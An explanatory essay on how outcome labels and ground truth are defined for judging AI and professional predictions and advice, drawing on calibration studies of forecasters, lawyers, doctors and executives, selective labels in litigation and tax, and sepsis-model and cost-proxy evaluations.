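# Outcome labels for evaluating AI predictions and advice in the professions

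## What counts as a correct outcome for a prediction or a piece of advice

Many professional decisions depend on an estimate of what will happen. Doctors choose treatments based on a patient's health risks, and banks decide on loans based on the risk of default. Colleges consider how likely an applicant is to drop out, and judges consider how likely a defendant is to reoffend if released before trial. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that statistical algorithms increasingly produce these estimates in all four fields. AI systems built on large language models now also tell patients and clients what to do.

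To judge whether an AI system is reliable, an evaluator has to compare its output with what turned out to be true. This requires an outcome label, which is a record of what happened in a case, used to mark an earlier prediction or piece of advice right or wrong. For example, a bank's record of missed payments is an outcome label for a forecast of default. Many evaluations have no such record and use something else as the correct answer. Ground truth is the wider term for whatever an evaluator treats as correct, whether an observed outcome, a test result or an expert's opinion. Despite its name, ground truth can be wrong, because an evaluator can score a system against a mistaken opinion in the same way as against a correct one.

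Even within medicine, labels come from many kinds of sources. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations on documenting medical data, lists a specialist's reading of a scan, a blood test that indicates a heart attack, a direct measurement such as height, and the output of another algorithm. It also includes proxies, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's need for it. Any of these sources can introduce bias.

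### Forecasts, diagnoses and recommendations

The outcome an evaluator should look for depends on what the system produced. A forecast concerns a future event, such as a company defaulting within a year or a patient returning to hospital within thirty days. An evaluator can judge the forecast by what happens, provided that the forecaster fixed a horizon and a resolution rule beforehand. The horizon is the time between the prediction and the date when someone checks the outcome, and the resolution rule is used to decide which outcome occurred. In a lawsuit, for example, a jury may find for the plaintiff but award only $20,000 on a claim of $200,000. The plaintiff may still regard the case as lost, and an appeal court may reverse the verdict two years later. An evaluator can therefore judge the forecast "the plaintiff will win" only if the rule specifies what counts as winning and when to check.

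A diagnosis concerns something that is already true or false, though hidden. Medical statisticians distinguish it from forecasting. In *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) call a model diagnostic if it estimates the probability that a disease is present, and prognostic if it estimates the probability of a future event. Professionals outside medicine also make diagnostic judgments, for instance when an auditor decides whether a set of accounts conceals a fraud.

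Researchers measure the accuracy of a medical test by comparing its results with a reference standard, as *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains. The reference standard is the best available test or procedure for establishing the true state of a case, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour. A test can never appear more accurate than the standard, because any disagreement between them counts against the test, even if the biopsy needle missed the tumour.

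Claims about diagnosis and prognosis are easy to confuse. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* (Costa, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two carefully, then illustrates its advice with a model meant to predict, at the beginning of pregnancy, which women will develop depressive symptoms. The data on 5,372 pregnant women come from a cross-sectional study, which takes its measurements at one point in time. The label, a score from 0 to 30 on a ten-item questionnaire, therefore records symptoms at the time of the survey. A good fit to that score is evidence about present symptoms, and only indirectly about later ones.

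A recommendation to take an action, such as operating, selling shares or accepting an offer, is correct if the action leaves the person better off than the alternative would have, by whatever measure the person cares about. A record of how the person fared is not enough to show this, because a patient who recovers after surgery might have recovered without it, and an investor who sold at a loss might have lost more by keeping the shares.

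### Why a recommendation is the hardest to check

The comparison is missing the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under the decision not taken. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case, a difficulty that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the fundamental problem of causal inference. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. Nobody can observe the score that the same child would have earned on the standard programme. *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient named Joyce who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years, but would have lived one year with a new operation. Nothing in her file could show that her doctors chose well.

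Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that are usually untestable. The first is to assume that nothing would have changed without the intervention. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This assumption is safe for most lamps but poor for patients or lawsuits. The second is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one, by comparing the average outcomes of similar groups of people who received different treatments. Much then depends on how people came to be in each group. Such a comparison could show that the standard treatment is better on the whole for patients like Joyce, but not that it was better for Joyce herself.

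Clinicians also never see how their own patients would have done on a different treatment, which limits what practice can teach them, as Kaul and Khurshid (2026) point out in *Position*. Evaluators of medical AI still rely on clinicians for expert labels, which are judgments by one or more professionals used in place of an observed outcome. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 published evaluations of language models that nominally dealt with treatment, and found that 702 relied on guidelines or human opinion as ground truth. They accept expert judgment of a system's empathy or its respect for social norms, where people are the final arbiters, but object to using opinion to settle what a treatment does.

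When several experts label the same case, researchers commonly treat their disagreements as noise around a true answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, argues that this can be wrong for counterfactual outcomes that treatment has made permanently unobservable, where experts may disagree because no one could find out the answer.

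A recommendation can also be correct and add nothing, because its value depends on how much better it is than the alternative. Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan (2026), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, distinguish tools that supply information from tools that support the choice of an action. They show that when a treatment rule uses a new test result, all of the gain comes from patients whose treatment changes. A test can predict very well who will respond most to a drug without improving anyone's health if the drug is the best choice for every patient.

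### Calibration and discrimination

Careful advisers state probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. If an adviser gives a client a 70% chance of winning, the forecast also implies a 30% chance of losing, so a loss does not prove it wrong. Evaluators therefore assess many forecasts together. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, the event should occur in about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event occurs than to cases where it does not.

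An adviser can be well calibrated without being able to tell strong cases from weak ones, and the reverse is also possible. In a court where half of all plaintiffs win, a lawyer who tells every client "50%" is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between cases. A lawyer who says 90% to every eventual winner and 80% to every eventual loser separates the two groups perfectly but badly misleads the losers about their chances. Formulas for scoring forecasts take account of both properties. Calibration is especially important for decisions, because a choice often depends on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Kaul and Khurshid name calibration, ahead of accuracy, as the key property for using predictions safely in decisions.

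### A settlement worked through

Suppose a client is suing for $200,000. An AI adviser puts her chance of winning at 50%. A trial would cost her $30,000 whether she wins or loses, and the other side offers $80,000 to settle. The expected value of going to court is $70,000, which is half of $200,000 minus the cost of the trial. Advocate Magazine's *Uprooting the decision tree* teaches lawyers the same procedure, including subtracting a plaintiff's costs. The offer is worth $10,000 more than the trial, so the adviser recommends that she settle.

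A trial would leave this client either $170,000 better off or $30,000 out of pocket. The $70,000 is an expected value, which is an average over many plays of the same game. *Decision Analysis* (2004) illustrates this with a wheel of chance that pays $20 or nothing and is worth $10 a spin. Some mediators distrust the method because it relies on such an average. JAMS's *Don't apply risk analysis to discounted settlement value* argues that lawyers who use it violate basic assumptions of probability theory, and that their formulas leave out the strain of long uncertainty and damage to reputation or relationships. The formulas do omit these things, and a client who dreads a trial might sensibly accept less than $70,000. The complaint about probability theory also has some force, because this lawsuit can happen only once. The 50% estimate can therefore be checked only as one of many forecasts by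 the same adviser.

The adviser has produced a forecast and a recommendation based on it. At a 55% chance of winning, the trial would be worth exactly $80,000, so settling and going to trial would be equally good for the client. If her real chance were 60%, the advice to settle would be wrong. If it were 30%, the advice would still be right, even though the forecast would be much further off. An evaluator who looked only at the recommendation would miss the larger forecasting error.

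The client follows the advice and takes the $80,000, so there will be no verdict and the 50% forecast will never have an outcome label. One verdict would not have proved the forecast right or wrong, but an evaluator could have counted it with the adviser's other forecasts to assess their accuracy. The recommendation to settle can't be checked either, because the $80,000 is on record but the result of a trial is a counterfactual outcome that no one can observe.

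When clients refuse to settle, the verdict can be used to judge that decision. *Let's Not Make a Deal*, by Kiser, Asher and McShane, compared the parties' settlement positions with the eventual award in 2,054 cases that went to arbitration or trial after the parties rejected a settlement proposal. According to a summary in *Making the right decision at mediation* (Gage, 2009), plaintiffs would have done better to take the last offer more than 60% of the time, at an average loss of over $40,000 per trial before legal fees, while defendants made the wrong decision in fewer than 25% of cases.

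These figures are weaker evidence of bad advice than they seem. If the client's chance of winning rose to 60%, the trial would be worth $90,000 and refusing $80,000 would be the right advice, but four in ten such clients would still lose and wish they had settled. With a 30% chance of a much larger award, refusing would also be sound, and seven in ten would regret it. The sample also leaves out everyone who settled, so it can't be used to test the advice this client received.

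### Four ways a label can fail

A label may record the wrong quantity. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need care but have records only of what their care cost. People who are ill but seldom see a doctor cost little, so a system can be well calibrated for cost and still predict illness poorly. A system trained on these labels will learn to pick out expensive patients, and an auditor who holds its maker to results measured against them will be enforcing the wrong goal.

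When a lawsuit settles, there is no verdict to use as a label. Lenders have a similar problem, which statisticians call selective labels. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls a small-loans company that had repayment data only for applicants its loan officers had approved. A model that is calibrated on the labeled cases may not be calibrated on the unlabeled ones, and training gets no direct evidence about them. A client who should have refused a settlement offer also cannot point to the verdict she would have won.

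Other labels come late. The result of pension advice given to a thirty-year-old, for example, is not known for more than three decades. By then, any calibration figure describes a system long out of use, developers have trained its successors without the result, and the people answerable for the advice may have retired.

A label that the advice has changed is harder to spot because the record looks complete. For example, a system warns that a patient will deteriorate, nurses step in, the patient recovers, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the file. Researchers call this performative prediction. *2-Step Agent* (2026) models a decision maker who learns from a system's predictions. It notes that calibration measures agreement with outcomes under people's past policy, and concludes that calibration cannot prevent the harm such learning may cause. If altered labels are taken at face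 value, sound warnings look miscalibrated, and advisers judged by results are marked down for warnings that worked. Training on these labels also lowers the risk estimates for the patients whom warnings save.

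## Which professions learn how their predictions turned out

Professions differ in how much their members can learn about their own results. A weather forecaster finds out within a day or two whether it rained, while a careers adviser may never hear how a client's working life went. Knowing this helps when evaluating an AI system in one of these fields, because the evaluator will usually depend on records that the profession already keeps.

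Evaluating a prediction starts with establishing which event settles it. In American weather forecasting, a chance of rain refers to at least 0.01 inches falling at a given point, usually the official rain gauge (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). Intensive care can offer an equally clear event, and *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* lists a clearly defined event among the study's important features. Hiring has no comparable event, because whether an employee turned out well is often a manager's opinion.

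Professionals may also see the outcome in only some cases, and the unseen cases may differ from the rest. *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* (Christensen-Szalanski) found that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray for patients they thought likely to have pneumonia, so they were less likely to discover the pneumonia they had missed. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) followed 481 cases that American lawyers had expected to go to trial, and only 31% did.

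Official checks on tax returns are rarer still. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had examined about 0.36% of individual returns for 2015 to 2023 by the end of its 2025 fiscal year, according to Sam Brotman's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026*, a tax firm's page. The IRS's *Compliance presence* gives an examination rate of 6.6% for taxpayers who reported at least $10 million in 2021.

Professionals may learn little even from an outcome that everyone can see. The outcome may be noisy, meaning that it depends heavily on chance or poor measurement as well as on the quality of the prediction. The advice may also have changed the outcome, as when a warning leads nurses to rescue a patient. The table compares ten fields in all these respects. Entries without a percentage describe how the work is usually organised and are not measured rates.

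| Field | Event that settles a prediction | Usual delay | Cases in which someone sees it | Noise | Does advice alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | At least 0.01 inches of rain at a gauge in a 12-hour period (Winkler and Murphy) | Up to 36 hours | Nearly all | Low, though one gauge stands for a whole area | No |
| Consumer credit | Borrower misses payments for a set period | One to two years | Only approved applicants, as at the small-loans company that D'Amour recalls | Moderate: illness or job loss can cause default | Yes: loan size and interest rate affect repayment |
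| Diagnostic imaging | Biopsy, further test or later course of the illness | Days to years | Mostly patients whom doctors send for more tests, a pattern Christensen-Szalanski found with X-rays for pneumonia | Moderate: the confirming test can be wrong | Not the disease at the time of the scan, but advice affects who has more tests |
| Prognosis | Survival, death or readmission by a fixed date, such as survival in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* | Days to years | Most deaths, but fewer other outcomes once patients leave | Low for recording a death, higher for symptoms | Yes: treatment changes it |
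| Litigation | Verdict, or a settlement measured against a stated goal | Months to years | Trial in 31% of cases and settlement in 59%, among cases that lawyers expected to try (Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues) | High: judges and juries differ | Yes: advice affects whether the case settles |
| Tax | Audit finding or court ruling | Often up to three years | About 0.36% of individual US returns (Sam Brotman) | Moderate: auditors miss errors and the law can be unclear | It changes what the client files, and perhaps the chance of an audit |
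| Investment | Return compared with a benchmark | Daily prices, but decades to separate skill from luck | Nearly all publicly traded holdings | Very high | Rarely, unless the orders are large enough to move prices |
| Hiring | Manager's rating, or whether the employee stays | Months to years | Only people whom the employer hired | High: ratings are opinions | Yes: training and management affect performance |
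| Psychotherapy | Change in a symptom score | Weeks to months | Clients who stay and complete the questionnaire | High: symptoms fluctuate and may improve without treatment | Yes: therapy aims to change it |
| Career advice | Earnings or satisfaction in the chosen work | Years to decades | Few: clients seldom report back | Very high: many other events affect a career | Yes: the client never lives the alternative |

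Litigation, tax and investment each have a serious gap in their records of outcomes, even though courts publish judgments, tax authorities check returns, and markets publish prices every day.

### Lawsuits that settle

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues studied cases that lawyers expected to reach trial within six to twelve months, but 59% settled out of court and another 10% ended through dismissal or some other procedure without a trial. Klerman (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, studied cases in which the lawyer earns a fee only if the client recovers money, and found a settlement rate significantly higher than earlier estimates. The data came from closing statements, which list the amount of any settlement or judgment and the lawyer's fee and expenses. An evaluator could use such records to check a forecast of what a client will receive even when no court gave a verdict,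 but could not learn from them whether the client would have won at trial.

The cases that do reach trial are unusual. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that they are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the reasoning with negligence cases. Imagine placing every case on a line according to how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is a point on that line, and any defendant beyond it loses. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the defendant's position with some error. From that estimate, each side works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. In the model, they go to trial if

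P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

The two sides go to trial only if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant about the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the difference between their estimates, multiplied by the damages at stake, is greater than what they would save by settling. That saving is their combined cost of a trial minus their combined cost of settling.

Suppose the damages are $200,000, a trial would cost each side $30,000, and settling is free. The right-hand side is then $60,000 divided by $200,000, or 30 percentage points. If the plaintiff believes the case lies exactly on the legal standard, she puts her chance of winning at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to himself puts her chance at 16%. The gap of 34 points is larger than 30, so they go to trial.

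Now suppose the case is weak, and the plaintiff's own estimate is two standard deviations below the standard, which gives her about a 2% chance of winning. The defendant's estimate is again one standard deviation lower, which puts her chance at about 0.1%. The two sides disagree about the facts as much as before, but their probabilities now differ by only about 2 points, so they settle. The same happens with very strong cases. As a result, close cases are more likely than clear ones to go to trial.

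This model assumes that the parties will settle whenever both prefer some amount to a trial, which Klerman and Lee consider far from obvious. Legal scholars have largely replaced it with models in which one side knows something the other does not. Those models also imply that tried cases are not a random sample, and Klerman and Lee report that the evidence largely confirms this.

Priest and Klein's better-known but more doubtful prediction is that, when both sides have the same amount at stake, the share of trials won by plaintiffs will tend towards 50% whatever the law says. In the model, this happens as the parties' estimates become more accurate, because the few cases still tried lie very near the standard and fall about equally on either side of it. Klerman and Lee find only modest empirical support for the prediction and note that most other models do not produce it. It is also hard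 to test, because there would be no trials if the parties' estimates were perfectly accurate, and nobody knows how many settled cases the plaintiff would have won.

An evaluator who scores a legal forecasting system only on verdicts will test it mainly on disputed cases. The score may be a poor measure of how the system would do on clear claims, although statistical methods can correct for some missing outcomes under suitable assumptions.

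### Tax returns that nobody audits

A tax adviser who tells a client that a deduction is lawful is predicting that it would survive a challenge, but usually nobody challenges it. In fiscal 2025, the IRS closed 497,621 examinations and processed almost 162.8 million individual returns. That suggests coverage of about 0.3%, but this is only a rough estimate because the examinations concerned earlier returns and included other kinds of taxpayer.

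Suppose an adviser prepares 1,000 individual tax returns and makes a serious mistake on 300 of them. At the overall audit rate of 0.36%, the IRS would examine about one of those 300. The other 299 clients would hear nothing and might reasonably believe that the advice was right. An AI developer who labeled every unaudited return as correct would draw the same wrong conclusion.

According to Brotman, an automated programme compares what taxpayers report on their returns with the forms that employers and other payers send to the IRS. Receiving no letter is therefore some evidence that a taxpayer reported wages correctly. It is much weaker evidence that a business expense was deductible, because no employer sends the IRS a form about that.

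Audited returns are also unrepresentative of the rest. The IRS uses a score to find statistical outliers, so auditors disproportionately examine returns that seem suspicious. They also audit rich taxpayers far more often. According to IRS figures for the 2021 tax year, the audit rate was 0.9% for incomes of $1 million to $5 million, 3.9% for those between $5 million and $10 million, and 6.6% for those above $10 million. An adviser with wealthy clients will therefore learn of more mistakes than an equally careless adviser with poorer ones.

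Staffing also affects how many outcomes are available. CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* reports that the IRS started 30% fewer examinations of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, after workforce reductions. An AI system's users may therefore have faced fewer corrections over that period even if the system did not improve.

### Investment returns and luck

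Everyone can see whether a portfolio recommended by an investment adviser beat the market, without waiting for a verdict or an audit. But the result may have little to do with the adviser's skill.

Fund managers measure this with the information ratio. It is a portfolio's average yearly return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return from year to year. A manager who beats the benchmark by 1.5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, has an information ratio of 0.3. If each year is independent and the manager's skill never changes, the expected t-statistic after T years is

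t = 0.3 × √T

A t-statistic measures how large an average is relative to the variation expected from chance. Researchers conventionally treat a value of about 2 as evidence of more than chance. Setting t to 2 gives T = (2/0.3)², or about 44 years.

After 44 years, such a manager would reach a value of 2 on average, so about half of equally skilled managers would still fall short. For 80% of them to pass, the test would need to run for about 90 years. Checking the results monthly instead of yearly doesn't reduce the time needed. It gives twelve times as many observations, but the average excess return in each month is also smaller compared with its standard deviation, and the two effects cancel out.

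Over shorter periods, luck can easily reverse the ranking of two managers. If returns follow a normal distribution, the skilled manager beats the benchmark in about 62% of years and still has roughly a one in six chance of trailing it after ten years. A manager with no skill has an even chance of being ahead by then, before fees. Over three years, the skilled manager's expected t-statistic is only about 0.5. It's unsurprising that researchers who wanted to judge chatbots' financial advice simulated its results over a lifetime, as Vereckey describes in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*.

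The calculation assumes modest skill. With an information ratio of 1, four years would be enough to reach an expected value of 2. The calculation also covers only the average return, and an adviser might predict other things. An evaluator can learn much sooner that an adviser's stated ranges are too narrow, because a few large misses are strong evidence of that.

### How well professionals are calibrated

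The St Louis office of the US National Weather Service supplied some of the most detailed evidence on forecasters. Winkler and Murphy asked fourteen of its staff to make extra forecasts during their normal shifts between November 1972 and March 1973. On 257 occasions, the forecasters gave probabilities for three consecutive 12-hour periods, producing 771 sets of forecasts. Each set included the average chance of rain at a single point in the area, which the service routinely issued to the public.

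The average of these point forecasts differed by 0.2 percentage points from the observed frequency of rain, which was about 23%. Since a constant forecast of 23% would have done equally well on this measure, Winkler and Murphy also compared forecasts with results at each level of probability. The match was still good, though the forecasts were mildly underconfident, tending to be slightly too high when the chance of rain was low and slightly too low when it was high.

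Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed results from several American programmes. They concluded that forecasters can give reliable (in meteorology, well-calibrated) probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures.

Doctors did less well in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of a 1981 study). Physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability that patients with possible pneumonia had the disease. But they responded to differences in how informative symptoms were, and they appeared to make correct use of base rates (how common a condition is among the relevant patients). They may have been better at comparing patients than at estimating each one's probability of pneumonia.

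Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues dealt with the shortage of verdicts by asking each lawyer to choose one case, name a minimum goal for it, and estimate the probability of achieving that goal or something better. They could then count a settlement as a success if it met the goal. But of the 859 lawyers who completed the first survey, 331 had cases that did not finish within the study period, and other losses reduced the final sample to 481.

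On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of meeting their goals and met them in 57% of cases. The errors were larger at the low and high ends, and in opposite directions. Lawyers who gave a probability of 45% or less averaged 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Those who gave between 46% and 65% were about right. Those who gave 86% or more succeeded only about 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

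Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were no better calibrated than the others. The researchers also asked some of the lawyers to think of reasons they might fail before giving a probability, but their average estimate was 64.3%, the same as that of the lawyers who weren't asked.

The lawyers' memories may explain why they had not learned to be more cautious. After each case ended, the researchers asked whether the lawyer had achieved the minimum goal, without repeating what the goal had been. About 66% said yes, but only 57% had met the goal they originally set. The lawyers had predicted a 64% success rate, so those who relied on memory would have found their predictions almost perfect. Two-thirds of those who missed their goal were pleased with the result.

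Finance executives were far more overconfident in a different kind of forecast, that of stock market returns. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, used more than 13,300 of these forecasts from a ten-year survey. The actual return fell within the executives' 80% intervals only 36% of the time. Executives who were miscalibrated about the market made similar errors about their own firms.

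The number of forecasts makes this result look more certain than it is. The executives were all predicting the same market, so one crash could make thousands of them wrong at once. If each forecast covered one year, a ten-year survey would contain only ten separate years of returns. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because ten independent, well-calibrated 80% intervals would contain four or fewer of the actual returns less than 1% of the time.

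Boutros, Bendavid and colleagues, in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual chief financial officers through 14,800 forecasts of the coming year's return over twelve years. The executives' central forecasts were unbiased. After a return fell outside an executive's forecast interval, the executive gave a considerably wider one the next time, but the intervals remained far too narrow.

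### How far feedback explains the differences

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind learning environments, where people receive prompt and accurate feedback on their judgments, and wicked ones, where the feedback is missing or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for recognising typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. The doctor felt patients' tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself, and every new case seemed to confirm his skill.

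Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with opposing views of expert intuition, reached a similar position in a joint 2009 paper. They argued that people should trust an expert's intuition only if the environment contains regular clues to what will happen and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn them. Practice with rapid, clear feedback provides that opportunity.

Calibration studies fit this explanation fairly well. Weather forecasters see the result of nearly every prediction within a day or two. Lawyers wait months, often see a settlement instead of a verdict, and may misremember what they were aiming for. Financial executives who forecast the market a year ahead get a clear result, but only once a year. These professions also differ in other ways that could affect calibration, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

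One difference between the professions is the base rate of the events they predict. Rain fell at a typical St Louis gauge in 23% of periods, while lawyers met their goals in 57% of cases. When an event is rare, a forecaster has more room to overestimate its probability than to underestimate it. If few of the patients in the pneumonia study had the disease, its rarity alone could explain some of the physicians' overestimation.

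Incentives probably matter more than feedback, at least in law. A weather forecaster gains little by exaggerating the chance of rain, but a lawyer may need to sound confident to attract clients. Spamann (2024) describes experiments in which students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute tended to overestimate the strength of their own case. Because the assignment was random, differences in past feedback can't explain the bias. Practicing lawyers choose which side to work for, so studies of real cases can't show the effect of the role as clearly.

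Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' figures also suggest that something besides feedback affects the accuracy of lawyers' predictions. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs and civil defendants both predicted success in 65% of cases on average, but the defendants' lawyers achieved it in 63% and the plaintiffs' lawyers in only 52%. Both groups worked in the same legal system and had similar experience, but their incentives differed because plaintiffs' lawyers often work for contingent fees and defendants' lawyers usually do not. The plaintiffs' lawyers may also have chosen more ambitious goals, so the comparison does not show that fees caused the difference.

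For a doctor, missing pneumonia can do more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. The doctor should allow for this by acting at a lower probability of pneumonia, not by raising the estimate of that probability, but it may be hard to separate the two in practice. Christensen-Szalanski found that most physicians acted as though they had a threshold for treating a patient as ill, and that the thresholds differed considerably between physicians. Some estimates that looked overconfident may have been high because the doctor was being cautious.

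The difficulty of the task is another possible explanation, but it accounts only for the executives' inability to predict the market, not for their confidence in the ranges they gave. Stock returns are much harder to predict than tomorrow's rain, and psychologists often find that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks. Still, a forecaster can be well calibrated about something unpredictable by giving a wide range of possible results.

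Comparing the same people on different tasks gives better evidence. The St Louis forecasters also estimated the chance of rain at one or more of twenty gauges across the area, which was not part of their official forecast. Their estimates averaged 24%, but at least one gauge recorded rain in 33% of periods. The forecasters' jobs and the weather were the same for both kinds of forecast, so neither can explain why they did much worse on the unofficial one.

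Feedback may not be the whole explanation even here, because the forecasters also had less practice with the second question. On 59 occasions, they gave a lower chance of rain somewhere in the area than at one gauge within it, and those two probabilities cannot both be right. They may also have been unsure what the question meant. Winkler and Murphy report a survey of almost 700 forecasters in which only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability and 36% preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the area. Whatever the cause, good calibration on a familiar prediction did not carry over to a closely related one, so an evaluator should test each kind of prediction separately.

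In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Before each of the last three sessions, participants received feedback, either simple outcomes or a measure of their performance. Feedback about calibration improved calibration. Because the experiment changed the feedback while keeping the task the same, it is more direct evidence than a comparison between professions, though it did not cover years of professional work. A lawyer could get calibration feedback by comparing all her 70% predictions with their results, if she wrote down each probability and goal before the case ended.

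## Defining the outcome to be predicted

Before scoring a prediction, an evaluator has to define the outcome precisely enough that two people with the same records would reach the same answer. A hospital system's warning that "this patient is at risk" and a lawyer's forecast that "the plaintiff will win" are both hard to check because they leave the outcome undefined. If the patient develops an infection three weeks later, one evaluator could call the warning correct and another a false alarm.

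A usable definition has six parts. The table applies them to a warning about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It defines the event by the SEP-1 criteria, as *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes them. US hospitals use these criteria to report on the quality of their sepsis care.

| Part | Question | Answer for the sepsis warning |
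|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen? | The patient shows two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours |
| Population | Which patients count? | Adults on general wards who have not met the criteria and for whom nobody has ordered antibiotics, blood cultures or a lactate test |
| Horizon | By when? | Within 24 hours of the prediction |
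| Freeze time | When does the prediction become final? | 8 a.m., using only what staff had entered in the record by then |
| Source | Which record settles it? | Vital signs and laboratory results in the hospital's electronic record |
| Rule for ambiguous cases | What if the record is unclear, or the patient leaves early? | Two doctors who have not seen the prediction decide. If they can't, the evaluator reports the case as unresolved |

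With these choices, "this patient is at risk" might become "at 8 a.m. on 3 March, this patient has a 20% chance of meeting the SEP-1 criteria by 8 a.m. on 4 March".

The freeze time is easy to overlook. If a lawyer raises her estimate of her client's chance of winning to 95% after the judge excludes the other side's main witness, she has made a new forecast. Scoring it doesn't measure the quality of the estimate he relied on when he turned down a settlement a month earlier.

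Kamran and colleagues removed a small number of patients with sepsis whose time of onset they could not determine. Removing a few such patients is reasonable, but removing many could make a system look better than it is, because unclear cases may also be the hardest to predict.

### How much the definition changes the score

Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a sepsis model, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

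*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) used 198,494 hospital visits to test the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells medical records software. The model scored patients every 15 minutes. The hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so the scores could not affect treatment.

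The researchers then applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same visits. Each gave a different AUROC, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of them. Sepsis-3, which is commonly used in research, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. A definition designed for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. A version of SEP-1 gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94.

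The choice of population made an even larger difference. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Much of the model's apparent skill probably came from separating very ill patients from those well enough to go home, which doctors can usually do without the model.

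### Cost in place of illness

A definition can be precise in all six respects and still name the wrong event. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used one that predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Cost was a proxy label, which is a recorded quantity used in place of the outcome of real interest. (A surrogate outcome, by contrast, is an early measurement that stands for a later outcome.)

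Cost is an attractive label because health systems already have the bills and the totals are undisputed, but it understates the needs of Black patients. The American health system spends less on them than on White patients with the same needs, partly because they have less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a risk score that predicted cost and found that, at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

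Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and his costs $6,000. A model that ranks patients for extra help by predicted cost will place him below her, even if it predicts both amounts exactly. Checking the predictions against more bills would not reveal the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. By that estimate, the proxy had cut their share by more than half.

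The researchers could find this only because they had a second, more direct measure of illness. An evaluator can test any proxy the same way, by checking whether the more direct measure differs between groups among cases with similar scores. The second measure may also have gaps. A count of diagnosed conditions, for instance, would miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, and so might hide part of the disparity.

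Cost would have been a sensible label for an insurer setting next year's budget. The mistake was using a forecast of spending to decide who needed care. Courts face a similar problem when a system predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, because the available data usually record arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

### Sepsis warnings that came after treatment

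The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows how much a model's measured performance can depend on which predictions an evaluator counts. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

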